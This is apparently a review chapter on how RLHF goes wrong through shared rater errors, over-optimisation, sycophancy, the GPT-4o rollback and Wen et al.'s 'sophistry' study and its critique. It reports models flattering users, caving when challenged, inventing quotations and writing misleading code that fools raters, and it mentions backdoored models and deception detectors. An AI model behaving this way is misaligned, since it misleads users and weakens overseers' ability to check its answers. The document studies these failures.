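Raters' errors do sometimes lean one way, though. Hosking's raters noticed fewer factual errors when the answers sounded more confident. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project in which raters liked summaries copied largely from the original text. Training on their choices produced summaries that the raters thought were good but the researchers found fairly poor. Stiennon's team responded by training its raters closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room.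 Its raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

Even if raters share an error, the reward model may not make the same error on the same question. Its training data may include no comparisons about the Great Wall, for example. If raters reject most popular myths but believe the one about the Great Wall, the reward model could learn to favour answers that correct myths, and score the right answer higher than the raters would. It could just as easily extend an error to questions that raters would have judged correctly. Shapira and colleagues proved that raters' bias carries over to the reward model's average scores if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors in predicting raters' choices.

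Wrong answers can score higher on average and still become less common, because the harder the training, the more its result depends on the highest-scoring answers. The paper gives an example, to which we add numbers here. Suppose answers that agree with a user's mistake always score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten scores 5, so that corrections average 0.5. If the starting model agrees with the user half the time, light training (β = 0.1) raises that share to 51%, but harder training (β = 1) cuts it to 15%, because the corrections that score 5 now dominate. Wrong answers can also become more common despite a lower average score, if a few of them are persuasive enough to outscore the right ones.

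### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They took factual questions from public tests and added a user's opinion. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking if it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

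The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the argument for amplification would apply only to that minority. The share was similar for all three models, regardless of size.

The team then used best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. Selecting from more answers made agreement more common where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less common where it had favoured correction. The theorem implies almost exactly this, so the result is informative because scores for one model's answers predicted what would happen with another's. The researchers also compared two versions of an existing open-source model, from before and after PPO, and found that the later version agreed with users more often.

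The two instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as their content. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound more encouraging, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to that tone. Not every prompt contained a factual mistake. In one of three randomly chosen examples in the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Finally, a reward model's preference for agreement could accurately reflect what raters chose, or it could be the model's own error.

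### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They looked for the trained model that stays as close as possible to ordinary RLHF without agreeing more often than the starting model did, and proved that it results from

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

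Suppose the user has said they think the wall is visible. With the 60:40 split, the penalty is 0.41 at any optimisation strength, because it exactly cancels the wrong answer's lead. The two answers then score the same, so a model that repeated the myth 20% of the time before training still does so afterwards.

The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers need to know which beliefs are false, and that is often what raters got wrong. Penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Developers also need to detect agreement automatically, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief through what it leaves out, and training could teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

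The team hasn't tested its version of the penalty. It cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophancy. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's other benefits than a cruder one.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Training can also go wrong when the raters are right, because the reward model only approximates their judgements. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

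In RLHF, over-optimisation means training a model so hard on the reward model's score that the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer measure what developers wanted. For instance, it might repeat a rare token that the reward model happens to score highly.

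Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimisation with human raters in 2020. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a dataset that grew to almost 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning. But as the researchers optimised harder against the same reward model, human preference for the summaries rose and then fell.

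This fall points to the modelling gap between raters' approval and the reward model's scores. Raters could see that the summaries had got worse, so asking them again exposed the problem, but it wouldn't expose an error that the raters share. For example, if they believe the myth about the wall, their approval keeps rising as the model repeats it more often.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a model. This "gold" standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons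 and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

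The parameter a sets how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The score is back to its starting level at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

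Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results substantially, but going through the same ones four times had no benefit. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

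Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the shortfall. First, the small reward model's score is partly noise, so some high-scoring answers are just lucky. If the noise varies as much as real quality does, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings only half a point of real improvement. Noise of this kind would slow the improvement but not reverse it. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to the second reason, which is that some answers are unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

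The gold standard is itself a model, so the experiment measures how far one reward model departs from another. The gold model learned from InstructGPT's raters and has whatever errors they shared. If it scored the myth about the wall above the correct answer, a language model that learned to repeat the myth would count as having improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture this kind of error, and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

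Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment with a similar limit. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one for reinforcement learning. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that reward model no longer came with higher scores from the other. The test can't detect errors that appear in both halves of the data, because they would raise both scores together.

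Later work has extended these results, mostly by again using a model as the standard of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues applied Gao's PPO formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted well, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove over-optimisation. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

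### How far limiting KL divergence helps

If a moderate amount of optimisation is best, developers could stop training at that point. Lambert calls the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, the main tool against over-optimisation in practice. Gao and colleagues found that in their PPO runs the penalty worked no better than stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Lambert takes a more favourable view of the penalty, writing that a stronger one reduces over-optimisation even when the model has moved the same distance.

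How much divergence is safe depends on how much the reward model has learned. In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues proved that the average improvement can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much the true reward varies between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, and in practice it risks over-optimisation. The logarithm grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful divergence from about 9 to about 13, and the greatest possible improvement by only about a quarter.

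Their results fitted this pattern closely for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though for the smallest a plain logarithm without the square root fitted about as well. The researchers measured quality with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used best-of-N selection and an idealised version of RLHF, and left tests with human preferences and real reinforcement learning to future work.

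These limits concern reward-model error, but when most raters share an error, there may be no safe amount of optimisation. In the wall example, the wrong answer becomes more common from the first step of training, so the best amount of training on that question is none. A cap on divergence also does little to prevent such a change, because the change requires little divergence. Raising the share of wrong answers about the wall from 50% to 88% takes a divergence of only 0.33, while Gao's best-of-N experiments went up to about 10. Gao and colleagues likewise note that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour with little divergence.

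A tighter limit also reduces the improvement from raters' good judgements. For the undecided model, when one question in five is misleading, lowering β from 5 to 1 raises accuracy on the misleading questions from 12% to 40% but cuts it on the others from 88% to 60%.

Developers can instead collect fresh comparisons as the model changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score, if a and b stay the same from round to round. The new comparisons would include the unfamiliar answers that the reward model had been scoring inaccurately. But if they come from raters who still believe the myth, each new reward model will learn to favour it again.

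## Agreement with the user's mistaken beliefs

Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when the facts call for correction. For example, a user who thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon asks a chatbot to write a quiz question about it. The chatbot gives "yes" as the correct answer and doesn't mention the mistake, even though it would have said no if the user had simply asked whether the wall is visible. Training on approval could plausibly encourage sycophancy, because a user's stated opinion is a strong clue to which answer will please.

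### Courtesy, warranted agreement and ignorance

To tell sycophancy from ignorance, researchers can ask a model about a myth with and without stating the user's opinion. If the model repeats the myth both times, it has probably just learned the myth. If it repeats the myth only when the user has endorsed it, its answer depends on the user's belief.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore measures "inappropriate agreement", which means endorsing what users claim, prefer or think of themselves when the model should correct them, add a caveat or push back. Its grading guide uses the visibility of the Great Wall from space as its example of an invalid claim. The guide also covers the opposite failure, in which a model challenges a valid claim.

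Courtesy is also distinct from sycophancy. In one of the study's examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to open several accounts and destroy the landlord's ratings. Both sample replies express sympathy. The sycophantic one also says that posting across platforms is just sharing what happened, while the better one recommends a single honest review and a report to the housing authorities.

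A model should sometimes change its answer because of what a user says. If a user standing outside a shop says it is closed, that is better evidence than the opening hours the model learned in training. But the question "Are you sure?" provides no evidence about facts such as a country's rice production or the date of a battle.

### Four kinds of sycophancy in five assistants

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with multiple-choice questions in which users first introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics, philosophy or language research. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez's team found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But OpenAI's pretrained models showed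 little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist tested them on the questions about language research in 2023.

People can reasonably disagree about politics, so matching a user's politics isn't necessarily a factual error. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used tasks where the user's opinion should have made little or no difference. They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, and found four kinds of sycophancy:

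- **Biased feedback.** The assistants commented more favourably on a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less favourably when the user disliked it.
- **Giving way when challenged.** GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubted this without giving a reason, it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.
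- **Biased answers.** When the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest fall, and GPT-4 was the most robust.
- **Repeating mistakes.** Assistants that could identify John Donne as the author of his poem "Song" often discussed it as Sylvia Plath's if the user had attributed it to her.

All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the tests couldn't show what the same models would have done without it. Sharma's team then looked for a cause in the feedback.

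### What raters and reward models preferred

The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features stayed the same, using a formula much like Chatbot Arena's correction for style.

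Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer an answer, but GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness labels and may have missed some of the errors that raters missed. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so an otherwise even split might become 56:44. That is a difference of only 0.24 in log-odds, although Shapira and colleagues proved that training can magnify such differences. Together, the 23 features predicted raters' choices 71% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

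A second experiment compared corrections of a user's mistaken belief with answers that agreed with it. The team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they prepared a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To find the most persuasive version, they generated 4,096 agreeing answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

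The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The difference in detail may partly explain this, since the brief correction offered no explanation. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Five raters without internet access also compared each persuasive answer with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

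These raters weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. When they chose the persuasive answer, they probably found it convincing. This is a gap between their judgements and the truth, but it comes from their limited knowledge and doesn't show that they enjoy flattery.

Sharma and colleagues then tested which answers a reward model would select. For each misconception, they instructed a model to write 4,096 sycophantic answers and used best-of-N to choose one. On the hardest misconceptions, even a perfect judge would have selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. The Claude 2 reward model selected one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, it selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

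Selection still reduced sycophancy overall, because the model started with instructions to be sycophantic. The reward model did better when each conversation it scored began with a request for truthful answers, so it had apparently learned something about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

Biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. The researchers concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. They also pointed out that reinforcement learning had not removed the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model strongly opposed it.

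### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

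The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted in the days after the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

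Before the release, OpenAI's standard test sets showed no problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to revealing a problem that users liked, for the same reason that held-out comparisons can't reveal a bias they share with the training data.

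OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an opt-in testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and use feedback that better reflects users' long-term satisfaction.

The episode is good evidence that a change in rewards can quickly make a widely used model more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. In its posts, OpenAI doesn't report what happened when it removed only that signal. It also doesn't say there how much of the main reward came from paid raters, so we can't tell whether raters' judgements had helped keep sycophancy down.

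A paid rater compares two answers under written instructions. The question is usually a stranger's, so the rater can prefer an answer that corrects a mistake without having to admit to making it. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer in their own conversation, without instructions, and may reward it for praising their plan. Users do know more about their own situation, and a thumbs-down often points to a real fault. But they have no reason to mark an answer down for an error they don't notice.

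Flattery may also win users' trust. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a 2026 study of advice about personal relationships, published in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues. AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical, and users could prefer and trust the sycophantic advice. If users do prefer it, a company that trains on user satisfaction has an incentive to keep the behaviour, and users may not complain.

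### How often preferred answers are the more agreeable ones

The Meta study tests the common explanation that raters generally reward agreement. The researchers used an AI judge to rate each answer in three datasets of human preferences on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. They then counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative.

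| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters, choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors, judging answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, choosing among four answers | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

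In all three datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment), the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. On valid factual claims, this preference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When the judge looked only for inappropriate agreement, the preference shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, which is what good raters should want.

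Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. That seems right for Community Alignment, but in the other two datasets ties make the preference look smaller than it is, because a tied pair gives no evidence about whether people prefer agreement. Without ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 52% in Community Alignment. A 59:41 split is a lead of about 0.36 in log-odds, close to the 0.41 in the example of the wall. Among pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately, that answer won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena.

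These percentages don't show that agreement caused the wins, because the more agreeable answer may also have been longer or clearer. Sharma's analysis of HH-RLHF tried to separate such features and still found that matching the user's beliefs helped. The two studies suggest that raters in that dataset modestly preferred agreement, often for good reasons.

The datasets differ most on invalid claims about morality or relationships. On these claims, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3. This fits the idea that people are worse judges when their own conduct or opinions are in question, since Chatbot Arena's visitors were judging answers to their own prompts. It isn't a clean test, because the datasets also contain different questions and answers. Even in Chatbot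 Arena, visitors who were wrong but had invited criticism preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

A reward model can learn to score sycophantic answers too highly even when raters make no mistakes. If most of the users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly favour answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. This error would be part of the modelling gap, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reducing it by rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting.

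The study's measurements depend on AI judges, which often disagreed. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict, out of three possible ones, on which of two answers was more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time. All three judges still found a positive difference in every dataset. Three of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. The team analysed people's choices but did not train a model on them, so the size of the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

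### Sycophancy from an AI judge's instructions

Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. In another part of the Meta study, the researchers had a language model write scoring rubrics for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

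The team chose 20 such qualities and wrote two rubrics for each, one that emphasised the quality and one that favoured its opposite. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, for 1,000 steps on an AI judge's scores under each rubric. Models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test conversations, compared with 36.93% for models trained with the opposite rubrics. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 pairs, and the average gap grew steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at the end of training.

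An ordinary judge with neither kind of rubric produced 37.89%, so emphasising these qualities added only about two points. The researchers had also picked qualities likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a carelessly written rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice.

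Training language models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, as described by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A reply can be both warm and accurate, as the better reply about the landlord shows. But a model may learn to be warm by agreeing if the examples or scored replies that teach warmth seldom include a kind correction.

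### User profiles and the latest measurements

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training when it is given facts about the user. Many chatbots store such facts and add them to later conversations. The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages in which invented users make doubtful or false claims and press the model to agree. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, and raised it for every model. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

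| Model | Inappropriate agreement without a profile | With a matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
| Grok-4 | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |

These are among the most recent published rates, though the companies have since released newer models. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so sycophancy isn't simply getting worse as models improve. Most commercial chatbots are trained partly on human feedback, yet their rates range from almost zero to nearly half, so developers can apparently counteract most of any pressure that human ratings create.

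The lowest scores should be interpreted with some caution. None of the test messages contained a valid claim, so a model that contradicted every user would have scored perfectly. A Claude model wrote the messages, which might have made them easier for other Claude models to handle. A Gemini model graded the responses, although Gemini models did not score well.

The profiles were also neater than what a chatbot would normally know about a person, and the researchers wrote each message to suit its profile, so they expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use. When 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile added 3.87 points instead of 6.97. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

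### How much human ratings explain

If raters' choices were the main source of sycophancy, it should appear or grow sharply when training on those choices begins. Yao and colleagues tested this on 13 open models from five families, each saved at different stages of training. They gave every model multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B."

Researchers measured separately how firmly a model held its answer and how far a user's suggestion moved it. They defined a model's lead as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to that of the suggested one. A model that gives the right answer 80% and the suggested one 10% has a lead of 2.08, while one that gives them 50% and 30% has a lead of 0.51. A suggestion that lowers both leads by one point would change only the second model's answer. Training after pretraining made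 the leads between two and twenty times larger, so a model can change its answer less often without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

Every pretrained model tested shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. Raters' choices can't have created this ranking of sources, because it existed before later training, which mostly preserved it. For a model trained to predict human text, it is reasonable to predict that an answer will agree with an expert's claim.

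The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin, as it was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while the finished models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. In the Tülu 3 family, DPO then reduced this tendency, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage.

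Supervised fine-tuning may still pass on human preferences indirectly, if its example answers come from models that went through RLHF. The experiment is also limited because its models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Yao and colleagues cite conflicting results from other teams. In one study, small pretrained models gave in to the user about half the time, while in another the behaviour grew mainly during training on preferences.

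Human ratings therefore seem to explain part of sycophancy, but not its origin and probably not most of the difference between chatbots. Their influence looks strongest when users judge their own conversations, and weakest in a dataset like Community Alignment. Nobody has yet measured how much of sycophancy they explain. That would require training otherwise identical models on comparisons with and without the preference for agreement, and none of these studies did so.

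## Whether RLHF teaches models to make wrong answers convincing

A sycophantic answer appeals to what the user already believes, but a wrong answer can also persuade someone with no opinion on the question if it quotes a source or is neatly argued. If training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing, raters will miss more of the errors that their judgements are supposed to correct. The main experiment on this found a large effect, but a later re-examination showed that much of it may come from an unusual set-up.

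### Sophistry, error and deception

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, coined the term "unintended sophistry" for when a model gets better at making wrong answers convincing without its developers intending it. The term doesn't imply that the model plans to mislead anyone.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong both before and after RLHF. Raters accept 20 of the 50 wrong answers before training and 35 afterwards. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but its errors have become harder to catch. If training hadn't made the wrong answers more convincing, raters would still accept about 20 of them.

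A test for sophistry needs a known correct answer, the same model before and after training, and people who judge both versions without knowing which is which. Unlike a test for sycophancy, it doesn't need the user to have an opinion.

In intended deception, researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to mislead, usually to study how to detect it. Wen's team argued that most earlier experiments on misleading AI were of this kind, so they couldn't show whether ordinary training would also make a model mislead people.

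### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues used two tasks in which they could check correctness without relying on raters. In QuALITY, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In APPS, it wrote programs to solve algorithm problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had an average of 34 tests.

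The starting models were small: Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, each fine-tuned on examples of its task. The researchers then trained them with PPO, using three different rewards:

- for reading, a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments
- also for reading, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena
- for programming, a rule that gave a program 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise

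The programming rule stood in for raters because there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49, so the rule predicted those verdicts better than true correctness did.

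For the final evaluation, 35 people hired through Upwork judged the reading answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
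|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly improved. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they aren't affected by changes in which questions it failed. Once the model had been trained with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. They had been wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, so the reading task was already close to the limit of what they could judge in three minutes.

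The raters didn't seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after RLHF, though the result for programs was barely statistically significant, with only ten people judging them.

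The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Raters' comments give some idea of what training changed. On a question about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed because of the statistics. The starting model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched to defending the other answer partway through.

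The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more convoluted logic, which made them harder to follow. In one example, its program passed 32.6% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.1%. The rater found the fault in the starting model's program by reading it, but could not follow the trained model's program and so wrote three tests for it, all of which it passed.

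Wen's team also tried a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from the RLHF experiment. Detectors that work on models trained to deceive may therefore fail when a model learns to mislead people without its developers intending it.

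### The missing story

In 2025, researchers who had planned to build on this experiment re-examined its code. They reproduced the part of the reading result that didn't need human raters. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model answered B to 88.5% of questions.

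The reason was in the code, which cut each story to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was necessary, but not nearly this much. The critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o answered no for 86% to 89% of the examples.

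The reward models received the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, but none of the story. They couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so they could score an argument only by how plausible it sounded. On most questions, the language model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so almost the only way to get a higher score was to make the argument sound better.

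The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, this time giving the full story to both models. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also stated in the new prompts that quotations would be checked against the story. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, and the learned reward rose with it.

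Because several things had changed at once, the critics ran another version that kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story mattered for learning to answer correctly. Unlike in the original, though, accuracy did not fall as the learned reward rose. This conflicts with the critics' claim that the missing text entirely explained the original pattern, since the text was missing here too. The new model or the new prompts must have contributed to the difference.

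The critics didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say whether people found the new model's remaining errors more convincing. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly could still have become better at making its wrong answers convincing. The critics also didn't rerun the training with the task-specific reward model, which had the same limitation, and they didn't rerun the programming experiment. The code for that experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

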